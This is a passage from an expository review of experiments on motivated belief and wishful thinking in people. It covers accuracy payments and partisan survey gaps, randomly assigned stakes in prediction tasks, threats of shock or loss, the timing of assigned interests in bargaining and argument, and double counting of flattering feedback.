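A preference for control could make correct updating look asymmetric. The first experiment implies that people inflated their reports by about 18% of their true belief. If Lena did this every time, she would report beliefs of 60%, 82% and 33% as 71%, 97% and 39%. Her log odds would seem to change by 2.4 after good news and by only 1.3 after bad news, even though she had weighed both correctly. This assumes the same proportional inflation at every level of confidence, for which the evidence is mixed. Comparing Lena's judgments of herself with her judgments of a stranger would not remove the problem, because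 she can bet on herself only when she is judging herself.

### Cheering for a party

In political surveys, people may report something they do not believe in order to support their side, which is called expressive responding. For example, a voter who knows that unemployment fell under a president she dislikes might say that it rose. Expressive responding can create a partisan gap, a difference between how members of rival parties answer the same factual question, even when both sides believe the same thing.

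In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues ran two experiments in which they paid Americans small amounts for correct answers and for answering "don't know". The payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. The researchers concluded that the gap in beliefs may be "more illusory than real", and that people often recognise how little they know.

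Paying for "don't know" gives uninformed people a financial reason not to guess in their party's favor. Suppose a voter thinks four possible answers are equally likely, and a correct one pays $1. Each guess is worth 25 cents on average, so she loses nothing by choosing the answer that makes her party look good. If "don't know" pays 33 cents, that guess costs her 8 cents on average. She will still guess if helping her party look good is worth more than that to her, so a partisan gap that remains after payment need not reflect sincere beliefs.

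Researchers disagree about who produces the gap. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), who also paid for accurate answers, attributed it to people who knew the right answer and deliberately gave the wrong one. Like Bullock and colleagues, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) emphasise guessing by people who do not know the answer. They found that commercial surveys often encourage guessing, and that removing the features responsible shrank partisan gaps by roughly 40%. Someone who guesses in their party's favour shows a motive but may hold no firm belief on the question.

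### What payment changes when it closes a gap

Suppose 70% of one party's supporters and 30% of the other's say that inflation rose last year, and paying for accuracy reduces the gap from 40 percentage points to 15. The 25-point drop may have come from people who knew the right answer but didn't give it until they were paid to. Payment may instead have made people think harder. Someone in a hurry might assume that prices rose under the other party, then remember the actual figures when money is at stake. Or people may have sincerely believed what suited their party until errors cost them money, as the trade-off model of motivated belief predicts.

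Varying when researchers announce the payment can help to separate these explanations. If people learn of it only after studying the evidence and must answer immediately, they have little time for further thought, but the payment can still discourage insincere answers. If the payment closes the gap only when people hear about it before seeing the evidence, it has probably changed how they reason.

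Neutral questions can help identify carelessness. If payment reduces errors on equally difficult questions in which neither party has a stake, and people take longer to answer them, greater effort is a plausible explanation for the smaller partisan gap too. If payment reduces only the errors that favour a person's party, and is offered early enough to change what people believe as well as how sincerely they report it, it is more likely to have corrected a motivated belief. Experiments that raise the accuracy bonus while randomly assigning what people want to be true test this more directly.

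Paid answers to political questions also depend on who decides what is correct. A voter who distrusts official statistics may report the official inflation figure because she expects the researchers to pay for it. The gap between the parties' answers would then shrink even though she still believes the figure is false.

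## Randomly assigning which outcome a person benefits from

Paying for accuracy can make reports more honest, but it doesn't show why an honestly reported belief is wrong. To test whether wishful thinking contributed, experimenters can randomly assign which outcome each person benefits from. Suppose 200 people predict a future wheat price from the same chart, and a coin toss decides whether each earns more from a high price or a low one. The two groups should know about the same amount about markets and be about equally prone to mistakes such as assuming that a rising price will keep rising. If the people who profit from a high price predict higher prices than the other group, their stake is the likely reason.

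Different priors can't easily explain such a gap, because a coin toss doesn't give anyone a good record like Omar's. Random assignment also separates the wish for money from pride. *Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) cites a 1968 study in which people at a racetrack became more confident in a horse after betting on it. They stood to win money, but they had also chosen the horse, so its defeat would have reflected badly on their judgment. People who are assigned a stake at random don't have this second motive, because they didn't choose it.

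The comparison works only if people know that their answers can't affect the outcome. It can't show which of the two groups is biased unless the experiment includes a third group with no stake in the outcome.

### Farmers and bakers

Mayraz ran such an experiment with 145 Oxford students, none of whom studied business, finance or economics. They saw charts adapted from real financial data and labelled as wheat prices, and predicted the price on a later day. "Farmers" received a payment that rose with the price, and "Bakers" received one that fell with it. Everyone could also earn an accuracy bonus, whose maximum ranged from £1 to £5 between sessions. Each student made 12 predictions, and a random draw decided which one counted for payment.

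Farmers predicted higher prices than Bakers, and a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.0002). Hedging can't explain it, because Farmers who wanted insurance against a low price would have predicted a low one, which would have narrowed the gap. Mayraz also found more bias among confident students and among those who thought market prices were predictable. If students had thought the price unpredictable and entered the number they hoped for, the least confident should have shown the most bias.

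The gap was larger for charts that left students less certain, as both the trade-off model and Mayraz's own model predict. Mayraz compared sessions with different bonuses to choose between the models. Under Brunnermeier and Parker's model, a bonus five times as large should have cut the bias to a fifth. The results rejected that prediction (p < 0.014) and were compatible with no change. Mayraz also halved the outcome stake in two sessions. The estimated bias roughly halved too, but there was too little data to rule out that it had stayed the same.

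One weakness is that Mayraz assigned roles by session, so everyone in the room had the same role. With only 12 sessions, a chance difference between rooms matters more than if each student had received a role separately.

Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022), in *Farmers and Bakers*, tried to replicate Mayraz's result online with 181 participants and found the opposite. On average, their Bakers predicted prices $427 higher than their Farmers did, whereas Mayraz's Farmers predicted £452 higher than his Bakers did. The predictions of participants with no role fell in between. Only Farmers with a high tolerance for risk predicted unusually high prices.

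The two experiments differed in ways that could matter. Huseynov and colleagues paid $10 only for a prediction within $50 of the true price, on charts that ran from $500 to $16,000. They showed Farmers and Bakers how the price would affect their profits, but they describe no payments other than this $10 reward and $8 for taking part. If the profits were hypothetical, participants had little reason to want a particular price. If they were real, hedging could have reversed the gap, and risk-tolerant Farmers would have had less need to hedge. The failed replication doesn't refute Mayraz's result, but it leaves it without independent confirmation.

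Huseynov and colleagues did find optimism in another experiment, in which cattle producers acted as buyers or sellers, watched videos of bulls and predicted their prices. The bias disappeared when producers also saw data on the bulls' breeding value, which fits the idea that wishful thinking needs ambiguous evidence.

### Stakes with known probabilities

There is no exact standard for what a person should believe after seeing a price chart, so Mayraz could compare the groups only with each other. *Belief updating* (Barron, 2021) used a task with a Bayesian benchmark. A computer chose one of two urns, one with five blue balls and three red, the other with three blue and five red. The 222 participants knew the prior probability of each urn. They then saw five balls, drawn one at a time with replacement, and reported a new probability after each. Under Bayes' rule, a blue ball should have raised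 their log odds on the mostly blue urn by 0.51, the natural logarithm of 5/3, and a red ball should have lowered them by the same amount.

For some participants, the mostly blue urn paid £10 and the other paid 10p, so a blue ball was good news. For others, both urns paid 10p. Barron found that participants gave good and bad news about the same weight, and on average they updated their beliefs almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. He also compared beliefs after a single ball between people who had equivalent information but differed in their stakes or in whether the news was good or bad. None of the 45 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference.

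Barron checked whether hedging had hidden a bias. Two groups had the same £10 stake and the same accuracy payment, but only one saw a table that added the two together. That group reported lower probabilities for the £10 urn, apparently because the table made it easier to notice that they could hedge. Barron then asked participants to report 20 probabilities they already knew, measured how far the payments distorted each person's answers, and corrected their earlier reports accordingly. After the correction, the two groups' reports were similar, and there was still no asymmetric updating.

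Other experiments with monetary stakes have had mixed results. *Testing Models of Belief Bias* (Coutts, 2019) found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, according to *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024). *Confirmation Bias with Motivated Beliefs* (Charness and Dave, 2017) used signals of known reliability and, as Barron reports, found a stronger response to good news. But its participants also gave extra weight to evidence that agreed with their priors. Those who preferred one outcome came closer to Bayes' rule overall, so a stake can bias beliefs even when it improves them.

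When participants know the probabilities, they may have too little room for wishful thinking. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, still told participants the probabilities but gave them two possible explanations for each signal. In one version, cart A and cart B each hold an urn X and an urn Y. A computer picks one of the four urns with equal probability and draws a ball. In cart A, 70% of the balls in urn X are purple, compared with 25% in urn Y. In cart B, 35% of the balls in urn X are purple, compared with 85% in urn Y. A purple ball is therefore evidence for urn X if it came from cart A, and for urn Y if it came from cart B.

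Someone who follows Bayes' rule considers both carts and concludes that the chance of X is 49%. A simpler approach is to consider only the cart that better explains the ball. Purple balls are more common in cart B, so a person who does this assumes cart B and puts the chance of X at only 29%.

Now suppose the person wants the answer to be X. In Qiao's model, this wish multiplies the odds of X within each cart. It also makes cart A seem a better explanation, because purple balls are more common in cart A's urn X. If the wish multiplies the odds by more than 1.71, someone who relies on a single explanation switches to cart A, and their belief jumps.

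| Belief that the urn was X, after a purple ball | No wish | Wish multiplies the odds by 1.5 | Wish doubles the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who weighs both explanations | 49% | 59% | 66% |
| Person who adopts the best-fitting explanation | 29% | 38% | 85% |

Qiao tested this with 193 students. Each completed 27 rounds in which both urns paid the same and 27 in which urn X paid about 13 cents more, with the order of the two sets randomised. Any habit of favouring X for other reasons should appear in both sets. The extra payment raised the reported probability of X by 1.7 percentage points overall. The increase was 8.4 points among students who adopted the single best-fitting explanation and 0.5 points among those who weighed both explanations.

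Qiao sorted students into these types using only the rounds with equal payments, so the bias itself didn't determine the sorting. But only about 17% of students, or roughly 33 people, fell into the best-fit group. A different assumption about random error raised this to about a third, and the best-fit group still responded more strongly. Qiao also expected a larger shift when the two carts fitted the ball almost equally well, since a weak wish could then cause a switch. The estimates were in the expected direction but weren't statistically significant, so it is uncertain whether switching caused the larger shift.

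### The threat of a shock or a loss

Most of these experiments offered people a possible gain, but everyday wishful thinking often concerns something people fear, such as illness. Engelmann and colleagues therefore mainly used threats in their five experiments, which had 1,714 participants in total.

In the first, a striped patch flashed on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and participants said whether it tilted left or right. Before each trial, they learned which tilt was dangerous. If the dangerous pattern appeared, they had a one-in-three chance of receiving an electric shock to the wrist within the next eight seconds. The safe pattern brought no shock. The researchers had adjusted the shock until each participant rated its pain between 7 and 9 out of 10. Participants' answers had no effect on the shock, but correct answers could earn a bonus, so participants did best by answering as accurately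 as they could.

The researchers measured wishful thinking as accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones. Suppose Lena gets 70% of patterns right when nothing threatens her. If she tends to see what she hopes for, she might get 74% of the safe patterns right and 66% of the threatening ones, a score of 8 percentage points. Her overall accuracy would still be 70%, so a researcher who counted only her errors would miss the bias. A habit of answering "left" couldn't produce the difference, because each tilt was dangerous in some trials and safe in others.

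The later experiments took place online and used money in place of shocks.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Outcome at stake | Accuracy bonus | Wishful thinking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | €1 or €20 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one patch | Loss of 10p or £5 | 10p or £8 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | General tilt of eight patches | Loss of £1 | 5p or £10 | 4.3 |
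| 4 | 407 | Majority colour among 100 dots | Loss of £1 | 5p or £10 | 8.5 |
| 5, losses | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Loss of 50p | £1 | about 14 |
| 5, gains | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Gain of 50p | £1 | about −5 |

Across the first four experiments, participants correctly identified 78.1% of safe patterns and 69.8% of threatening ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the threat removed almost a third of their advantage over chance. Harder patterns increased wishful thinking in all four experiments. In the first experiment, wishful thinking was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and about 2.5 points for the others.

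Some people consistently showed more wishful thinking than others. In experiments 2 to 4, participants' scores in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their scores in the other half. A minority showed the opposite bias and saw threats too often.

### Bonuses, stakes and effort

Engelmann and colleagues based their predictions on a version of the trade-off model that includes a penalty for fooling oneself. For their experiments, this version predicts more wishful thinking when the threat is larger, and less when the pattern is clearer or the bonus is larger.

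The prediction about clarity held, but the other two did not. The high bonus was between 20 and 200 times the low one, yet wishful thinking did not fall significantly overall in any of the first four experiments. In experiment 2, wishful thinking was 16.6 points with a 10p bonus and 17.0 with an £8 bonus. Participants had noticed the bonus, because they took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder when it was high. A loss 50 times as large raised anxiety from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, but the 2.7-point increase in wishful thinking was not statistically significant.

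These results don't fit Mayraz's model well either. It correctly predicts that the bonus makes no difference, but it also predicts more bias when people have more at stake. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that self-deception may instead carry no penalty up to a limit and be impossible beyond it. The limit depends on how ambiguous the evidence is, so people distort their beliefs as far as the evidence allows, whatever they stand to gain or lose.

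A bonus could still reduce wishful thinking if it led people to collect clearer evidence. Participants could gather little evidence from a patch that vanished after 150 milliseconds, so in experiment 4 participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of the 100 dots were red or blue. The higher bonus raised accuracy by about 1.6 points but didn't significantly reduce wishful thinking overall.

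Afterwards, 53% of participants said they had never counted the dots, 38% said they sometimes had, and 9% said they always had. The higher bonus reduced wishful thinking among those who sometimes counted, but not among those who never did. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little wishful thinking with either bonus. But participants chose whether to count, so the groups may have differed in other ways. A stronger test would randomly assign some people to count.

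### Other explanations for the shock and loss results

Participants may have answered "safe" because they felt that their answer could prevent the shock or loss, an illusion of control. The instructions said that it couldn't, and at the end of experiments 2 to 4 the researchers asked participants what had determined their losses. Wishful thinking was 8.3 points among the 81% who answered correctly and 9.7 points among the others, which was not a significant difference. An illusion of control is therefore an unlikely explanation, although people can act on a superstition that they would reject if asked.

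Two findings count against the alternative explanation that fear distracted people who had seen the threatening pattern correctly. First, distraction should have been worst for easy patterns, because people could be surer that a threat was coming, but wishful thinking was greatest for hard ones. Second, distraction should have lowered average accuracy compared with trials in which no loss was possible. In experiment 4, average accuracy was almost the same with and without the threat of loss. In experiment 2, it was 2.7 points lower with the threat, a small difference compared with the 16.5-point gap between safe and threatening patterns.

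Hedging would have worked against the finding, as in Mayraz's experiment, because people who wanted insurance would have reported more threats.

A harder objection is that participants who have no idea which pattern appeared lose nothing by choosing the pleasant answer, so their choice may not reflect a belief. Such choices would become more common with difficult patterns and stay equally common with a high bonus, as the researchers found. Engelmann and colleagues report some reason for concern from a 2007 review by Krizan and Windschitl, which found that people's wishes affected their predictions but not the confidence or probabilities they stated.

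Experiment 1 best answers this objection because participants also stated their confidence, and could earn more by stating it honestly. Someone with no idea would have reported 50% confidence whichever answer they picked, so their guess would not have biased the stated probabilities. Engelmann and colleagues found similar results for these probabilities and for accuracy. On average, participants put the chance that they had seen the shock pattern at 48.6%, when it was really 50%. The online experiments, which found some of the largest effects, recorded only which pattern people chose, so pleasant guesses may account for part of those effects.

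### Why gains and losses differ

Experiment 5 compared gains and losses while keeping the possible earnings the same. One group started with £16 and lost 50p whenever the bad pattern appeared, while the other started with nothing and gained 50p whenever the good pattern appeared. Over 32 trials, both could expect to finish with £8. The loss group showed about 14 points of wishful thinking, but the gain group leaned about 5 points towards pessimism. If only final earnings mattered, wishful thinking would have been equal in the two groups.

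The loss group reported more anxiety and the gain group more excitement, so the researchers suggested that fear and anxiety drive wishful thinking. In experiments 2 and 4, more anxious participants also tended to show more wishful thinking, though the link was weak. But in experiment 2, larger losses made people more anxious without clearly making them more wishful, which is harder to reconcile with this explanation.

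Hedging may explain the pessimism about gains. A participant who reports the pattern that pays nothing still collects the accuracy bonus if they are right. The pessimism was small and not significant among participants who described themselves as risk-seeking, and so had less reason to hedge. People facing losses could also have hedged, but the researchers suggest that using a bonus to offset a loss is a less obvious opportunity.

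The difference between gains and losses could help explain why Barron found no bias, but it can't explain every result, because Mayraz's participants and Qiao's best-fit group showed wishful thinking about gains. Barron's task also differed in giving people exact probabilities and a single explanation for each ball. An experiment that varied both how ambiguous the evidence was and whether people stood to gain or lose could show how much each matters.

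### What a larger accuracy bonus can diagnose

An error that survives a large bonus can still be motivated, even though the trade-off model may suggest that it is an honest mistake. Engelmann and colleagues created a motive by varying which pattern was dangerous, and the resulting bias survived much larger bonuses.

An error that shrinks with a larger bonus may still be an honest mistake, because counting the dots corrects both honest and wishful misjudgments.

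Simmons and Massey (2012) offered football fans up to $50 for accurate predictions about their own team, and the fans were still too optimistic. This makes it less likely that they were only showing support, since a fan who privately expected a defeat would have reduced their chance of winning the money by predicting a win. But it doesn't show that loyalty caused the optimism, because the fans may have known more about their own team's strengths than about its opponents'. A bonus can't correct that imbalance if people have no time or means to learn more.

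A larger bonus is more informative when researchers also assign the outcome stake at random, because they can use the stake to find out whether there is a motive and the bonus to test how it works. If the gap between the groups stays the same even though people take longer to answer, they are probably not weighing the comfort of the belief against its cost. If the gap shrinks only in tasks where effort produces clearer evidence, the extra evidence is the more likely cause. Researchers also need to measure effort, because the gap would stay the same if nobody noticed the bonus.

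Experiments with small payments also can't show what would happen if errors were very expensive. In experiment 2, the £8 bonus depended on one answer drawn from as many as 48, so each answer was worth about 17p on average. Engelmann and colleagues estimate that wishful thinking cost a participant at most about 87p in expected earnings, roughly what they could earn by working for ten minutes on the same website. People might accept that cost for a little comfort but reason more carefully when they could lose a month's wages.

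## Changing when, or whether, a person has an interest in the answer

In the experiments with randomly assigned prizes and losses, people knew what they had at stake before they saw the evidence. Their stake could have changed how they interpreted the evidence, or it could have biased their belief after they had interpreted the evidence fairly. To separate these possibilities, researchers can give everyone the same evidence and the same kinds of stake, but tell some people their stake only after they have read the evidence.

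### Why the order should not matter

The order of evidence doesn't affect a Bayesian's final belief, because evidence adds up in log odds and a sum is the same in any order. This holds even when one piece of information changes the meaning of another. Suppose Lena thinks it 50% likely that she finished in the top half, and a message says that she did. The sender either looked up her result or tossed a coin, and she thinks these equally likely. If she reads the message first, she moves to 75%. She then moves to 100% if she learns that the sender looked up her result, or back to 50% if she learns that the sender tossed a coin. If she learns what the sender did first, she stays at 50% until she reads the message, then ends at the same 100% or 50%.

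Little and Nunnari model how a motive could break this rule. In their model, people take in only some of the evidence. Once they know what they would like it to show, they take in more welcome evidence and less unwelcome evidence. People who don't yet know their interest can't filter this way, and the model assumes that they don't reconsider everything when they find out.

Suppose Lena reads two statements for a proposal and two against it, each strong enough to shift her log odds by 0.5. She knows she will have to argue for the proposal, so she takes in 90% of the favourable material and 60% of the unfavourable. Her log odds rise by 0.3, which raises her confidence in the proposal from 50% to 57%. The confidence of someone with the opposite task falls to 43%. If both learn their sides only after reading, they take in equal shares of the favourable and unfavourable material and stay at 50%.

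The design would not detect a motive that biases a person's belief only once, like the one that made Lena indistinguishable from Omar. Little and Nunnari reply that people with such a motive will still converge as evidence accumulates.

### The motorcyclist and the driver

Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer (1995) used a timing design in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. Participants read 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. They predicted how much a judge had awarded and said what settlement a neutral person would call fair. They earned a $1 bonus if their prediction was within $5,000 of the award. Each participant playing the motorcyclist then had 30 minutes to settle with one playing the driver. Delay cost both of them legal fees, and if they did not settle, they had to accept the judge's award, which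 was $30,560.

Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the testimony. Others learned it just before negotiating, after they had read the testimony, made their prediction and judged what was fair. Pairs who knew their sides from the start settled less often. Bluffing can't easily explain this, because everyone knew their side by the time they negotiated and could have bluffed equally well. Autor (2006), in the lecture slides *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, notes that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the researchers controlled for how differently the two sides saw the case.

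However, the people who learned their side late had also written down an unbiased estimate. They may have stuck to that number because they had committed to it. So the experiment shows that an early interest biases people more than a late one, but not whether the bias arises during reading.

In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Settlements were again less common when participants knew their side first, but the effect was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the replication favoured a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication successful, partly because the self-serving weight that participants gave to legal arguments accounted for the whole effect. At least the size of the original result now looks doubtful.

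Another experiment with the same case suggests that people had overlooked unwelcome evidence they could find when asked. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) assigned 98 business students to sides before they read the testimony, and asked half of them to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Without the list, 35% of pairs failed to settle, and students playing the motorcyclist predicted awards $21,783 higher than those playing the driver did. With the list, 4% failed to settle and the gap was $4,676.

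The instructions also warned them that judges' awards often disappoint both sides, so some may have adjusted their predictions without reconsidering the testimony. But in the researchers' earlier work, telling people about the bias had reduced neither the bias nor the number of failed negotiations. People expected their opponent to be biased but thought they themselves were not. Babcock and Loewenstein's (1997) review of these experiments, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information.

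### Advisers and debaters

Gneezy and colleagues (2020), in *Bribing the Self*, applied the timing design to financial advice. Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission for recommending a particular one. Some learned about the commission before they judged the investments and others afterwards. The commission influenced recommendations more when advisers learned about it before judging the investments.

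This comparison helps separate self-deception from ordinary dishonesty. An adviser who is willing to lie for a commission can do so no matter when she learns about it. An adviser who wants the money but also wants to feel honest has to convince herself that the investment is the better one, which is easier before she has formed an opinion. As an exception, Little and Nunnari mention Pace and colleagues (2025), who found no similar order effect when people made decisions about their own consumption and had nobody else to persuade.

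Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied debaters at international competitions. These competitions assign teams to a side at random, so the side a debater argues doesn't reflect what they already thought. Debaters came to hold factual beliefs that suited their side and became more confident in its position. The effects were smaller than in laboratory experiments, but they persisted after an hour of hearing both sides and when the accuracy bonus was ten times larger.

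The bonus result makes it hard to dismiss the debaters' answers as team spirit, and it resembles Engelmann and colleagues' findings with threats of shocks and losses. But the debaters may still have cared about accuracy. Someone who has thought of ten arguments for one side and two for the other may honestly report the conclusion those arguments support. Random assignment shows that being assigned a side changed the debaters' beliefs, but it can't show when they changed without a group that learned its side later.

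### Endorsements and assigned arguments

Party loyalty could work the same way as an assigned side, and Little and Nunnari tested both in similar experiments. In the first, they recruited 1,500 Democrats and Republicans and showed them six real ballot propositions. Each proposition had supporters and opponents among politicians in both parties, so the researchers could choose which politicians to show without deceiving anyone. For example, some participants saw two Democrats who supported ranked-choice voting in Colorado and two Republicans who opposed it. Each participant also read a short reason for or against the proposition, either before or after the endorsements.

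Some of the results could reflect either political bias or participants' trust in their own and their party's judgment. Seeing that their party supported a proposition raised participants' stated chance of voting for it by about 12 percentage points, more than twice the effect of a favourable reason. Participants also rated reasons about 10 points more persuasive, on a 100-point scale, when the reasons agreed with their initial opinion. The order of the information offers a better test, because loyalty can't distort how people read a reason before they know where their party stands.

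In the second experiment, another 1,500 Americans saw no endorsements. They wrote an argument for or against each of three propositions, and could earn a bonus if the researchers found theirs more persuasive than another participant's. The researchers randomly assigned which side they argued, and whether they learned their side before or after reading four statements about the proposition. The table shows how much each interest changed people's final likelihood of voting for a proposition.

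| | Learned after the other information | Learned before the other information |
|---|---|---|
| Own party supports the proposition, rather than opposing it | 12.5 points | 11.7 points |
| Participant must argue for the proposition, rather than against it | 7.1 points | 11.8 points |

For endorsements, the small difference between the columns is in the opposite direction from the prediction and could easily be due to chance. The estimate is precise enough to rule out an increase of much more than one point. For assigned arguments, learning the side first added 4.7 points, a difference that would rarely occur by chance. The effects were about half as large, but still significant, when participants earned money for predicting how many other people would support the proposition. This makes it less likely that participants only wanted their answers to match the argument they had just written.

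Only the extra 4.7 points depend on when people learned their side. The 7.1 points that remained when they learned it late are harder to interpret, because writing an argument brings new reasons to mind, and someone with no wish to believe those reasons might still find them convincing.

Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may bias how people process information more than party loyalty does. But the propositions in the endorsement study had no strong connection with either party, which may have given participants little reason to defend them. The researchers reply that they needed such propositions to assign endorsements at random, and that people who already have strong views on an issue such as abortion probably also know where the parties stand.

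### First impressions, forgetting and attention

An order effect could arise without a motive if people give more weight to whatever they learn first. The endorsement study makes this less likely, since endorsements also came either first or last and their position made no difference. Being assigned a side also gives a participant no information about whether a proposition is good, so it can't create a good or bad first impression of it. The two studies aren't perfectly comparable, because participants in the arguing study read four statements instead of one and knew that they had to write something.

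To test whether people instead forget unwelcome statements sooner, Little and Nunnari later asked participants which phrases they had seen. Participants remembered statements that supported their side better, relative to other statements, when they knew their side in advance, but only by about 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Forgetting, at least of the kind these questions could detect, therefore explains little of the effect.

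There is better evidence that people read the statements differently when they know which side they will argue. Participants reported their opinion after each statement, and those who knew they would argue for a proposition became steadily more favourable to it than others who had read the same mixture of statements. This drift accounted for about half of the order effect. In their arguments, participants also used more statements from their own side than from the other, and this gap was larger when they had known their side while reading. Little and Nunnari did not plan these two tests in advance, so they call the evidence suggestive. They also cite Zhang and Rand (2025), who found that rewarding people for attending to certain information had a similar effect to giving them a side to argue.

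It is hard to tell whether that result shows a motivated belief or an honest mistake. A person who has to defend a proposal has a practical reason to study the points in its favour, even if she doesn't care whether the proposal is good. If she forgets to allow for her one-sided reading, she will honestly judge the proposal too favourably. Or she may want to believe her own case because sincere people are more persuasive. Both accounts predict the order effect. To tell them apart, an experiment would need people to study one side closely but gain nothing from persuading anyone.

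### Errors that appear only where they help

Researchers can't introduce some interests partway through presenting the evidence, because people already have them. Most people, for instance, already want to keep their own money. Researchers can instead give people the same opportunity for error in several situations and vary whether the error would benefit them.

In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) tested whether people use risk as an excuse not to give. People give less when a donation might fail to do any good, but this could simply mean that they dislike risk. Exley had participants choose between certain and risky payments, some for themselves and some for a charity, and varied whether the choice set their own money against the charity's. Participants treated risk to the charity much like risk to themselves when there was no such tradeoff. When there was one, they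 became more averse to risk for the charity and less averse to risk for themselves. Both changes made it easier to keep the money, and a general dislike of risk can't explain why they went in opposite directions.

However, Exley measured choices, and participants may have known the odds. The experiment shows that people can use risk as an excuse, but not that they came to believe anything false.

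In *Motivated Errors* (2024), Exley and Kessler found that people make mistakes in basic addition when a wrong total leads to a more pleasant belief. Suppose Lena must add up several small amounts to decide whether a donation is large enough to justify giving up $5. If she adds correctly when all the money goes to charity but gets too low a total when her own $5 is at stake, a general inability to add doesn't explain her mistake.

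Hagenbach and Saucet (2025) found a similar pattern in a game where one player decides what information to disclose to another. A player who withholds information often has something to hide, so the other should be sceptical. People could reason this way, but they did so less when taking the disclosure at face value led to a pleasant conclusion than when it led to an unpleasant one.

### Counting a flattering message twice

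People who double count related evidence, as Lena did with her two friends, may not understand that it came from one source. Bolte and Fan (2022), in *Motivated Mislearning*, tested whether people also do it because they like the conclusion the evidence supports. Participants spent five minutes on visual reasoning puzzles from an IQ test, then estimated their chance of having scored in the top half. A computer produced a blue report and a green report on whether they had, each with a two-thirds chance of being right. A computer player called Ann relayed the blue report. Another, called Bob, was equally likely to relay the blue report or the green one, without identifying which.

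If Ann and Bob disagreed, Bob must have passed on the green report. If they agreed, he had probably repeated Ann's. For someone who thought both halves equally likely, two separate reports would agree five times in nine, while a repeated report would always agree. When the two agreed, the odds that Bob had brought new information were therefore 5 to 9, a probability of 36%. The benchmark depended on the participant's prior and the content of the reports, but it stayed between 25% and 40%.

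Whether two messages are separate or one may repeat the other also affects what people should believe about their scores. Suppose Lena starts at 60% and both players say "top". The two messages multiply her odds by 2.5, to 79%, if she allows for possible repetition, and by 4, to 86%, if she treats them as certainly separate.

Bolte and Fan found that participants generally overestimated the chance of new information, whether the reports were flattering or unflattering. Among those who had scored in the bottom half, the average estimate was 49% after two flattering reports and 46% after two unflattering ones, both above any possible benchmark. Across the 444 participants in this treatment who saw matching reports, those with flattering ones gave estimates about 4 percentage points higher, after adjustment for the benchmark and for which half people had scored in. The researchers had to adjust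 for scores because accurate reports are more often flattering for better test-takers, who also made fewer mistakes about repetition.

A second group judged a neutral question. Each participant was told that a computer had drawn one of 20 balls, each marked "TOP" or "BOTTOM". The share marked "TOP" matched the participant's earlier estimate of their chance of scoring in the top half. Participants then received reports about the ball from Ann and Bob under the same rules. They also underestimated repetition, but "TOP" reports did not make them more likely to think that Bob had brought something new, and if anything made them slightly less likely to think so. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, so the wording of the reports probably does not explain the first group's lean towards flattering ones.

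The bias was too small to show up in some measures. Participants also guessed yes or no whether Bob had repeated Ann, and flattering reports had no detectable effect on those guesses. The reports had mainly moved people from probabilities below 50% to exactly 50%, and many of these people still guessed that Bob had repeated Ann's report. Participants did not clearly give good news about their scores more weight than bad news. They gave flattering pairs 64% of the proper weight and unflattering pairs 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bolte and Fan calculate that a bias of this size about repetition could have widened that gap by at most about 3 percentage points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a motive can worsen double counting, but weak evidence that it leads people to overrate themselves.

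### When a motive works through a real limit

These results make it difficult to sort errors into motivated and honest ones. Double counting is a cognitive limit, since people do it even when they have no stake in the balls, but it also makes wishful thinking easier. A participant who thinks Bob had a 49% chance of bringing new information is probably wrong for both reasons, and we can't tell from a single answer how much each contributed.

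Averages can show more if the experiment includes a neutral version. Suppose 40% of people add up a list wrongly when the wrong total excuses them from giving, and 20% when it obliges them to give. That difference suggests a motive but doesn't show whether the motive creates convenient mistakes or makes people check inconvenient ones. If 30% make the error when the total has no consequences for them, the motive does both. Of every 40 people who make the convenient error, about 30 would probably have made it anyway, but a researcher can't tell which 30. Bolte and Fan found something similar. Compared with the neutral task, people neglected repetition more when the reports flattered them, and about as much or less when the reports didn't.

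An error that disappears with help may still have had a motive behind it. Listing the weaknesses of a case nearly closed the gap between motorcyclists and drivers, even though their assigned sides had caused the gap. If Ann and Bob labelled their reports by colour, double counting would probably disappear too, including the flattering part, because the labels would remove the real uncertainty that made wishful thinking possible.

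## Feedback about oneself compared with neutral feedback

Bolte and Fan pair a question about participants' own scores with a neutral question about balls, a common design in research on asymmetric updating. In the standard task, participants take a test, often one like an IQ test, and state the probability that they finished in the top half. They then receive several messages about their rank, each with a known chance of being right, and restate the probability after each one. The control task keeps the same numbers but concerns something participants have no reason to care about. Like Little and Nunnari's experiments, this design can detect a motive that affects how people take in new information, but not a wish that biased their belief once, before the messages arrived.

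### Separate weights for good and bad news

Researchers estimate the weight people give to each kind of news with a regression in log odds. For messages that are right 75% of the time, and so should shift log odds by 1.10 either way, the regression assumes that, apart from random error,

log odds after good news = *d* × log odds before + *g* × 1.10

log odds after bad news = *d* × log odds before − *b* × 1.10

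Here *d* is the weight on the prior, *g* the weight on good news and *b* the weight on bad news. Under Bayes' rule, all three equal 1. A person is conservative if *g* and *b* are both below 1, and favours good news if *g* is larger than *b*.

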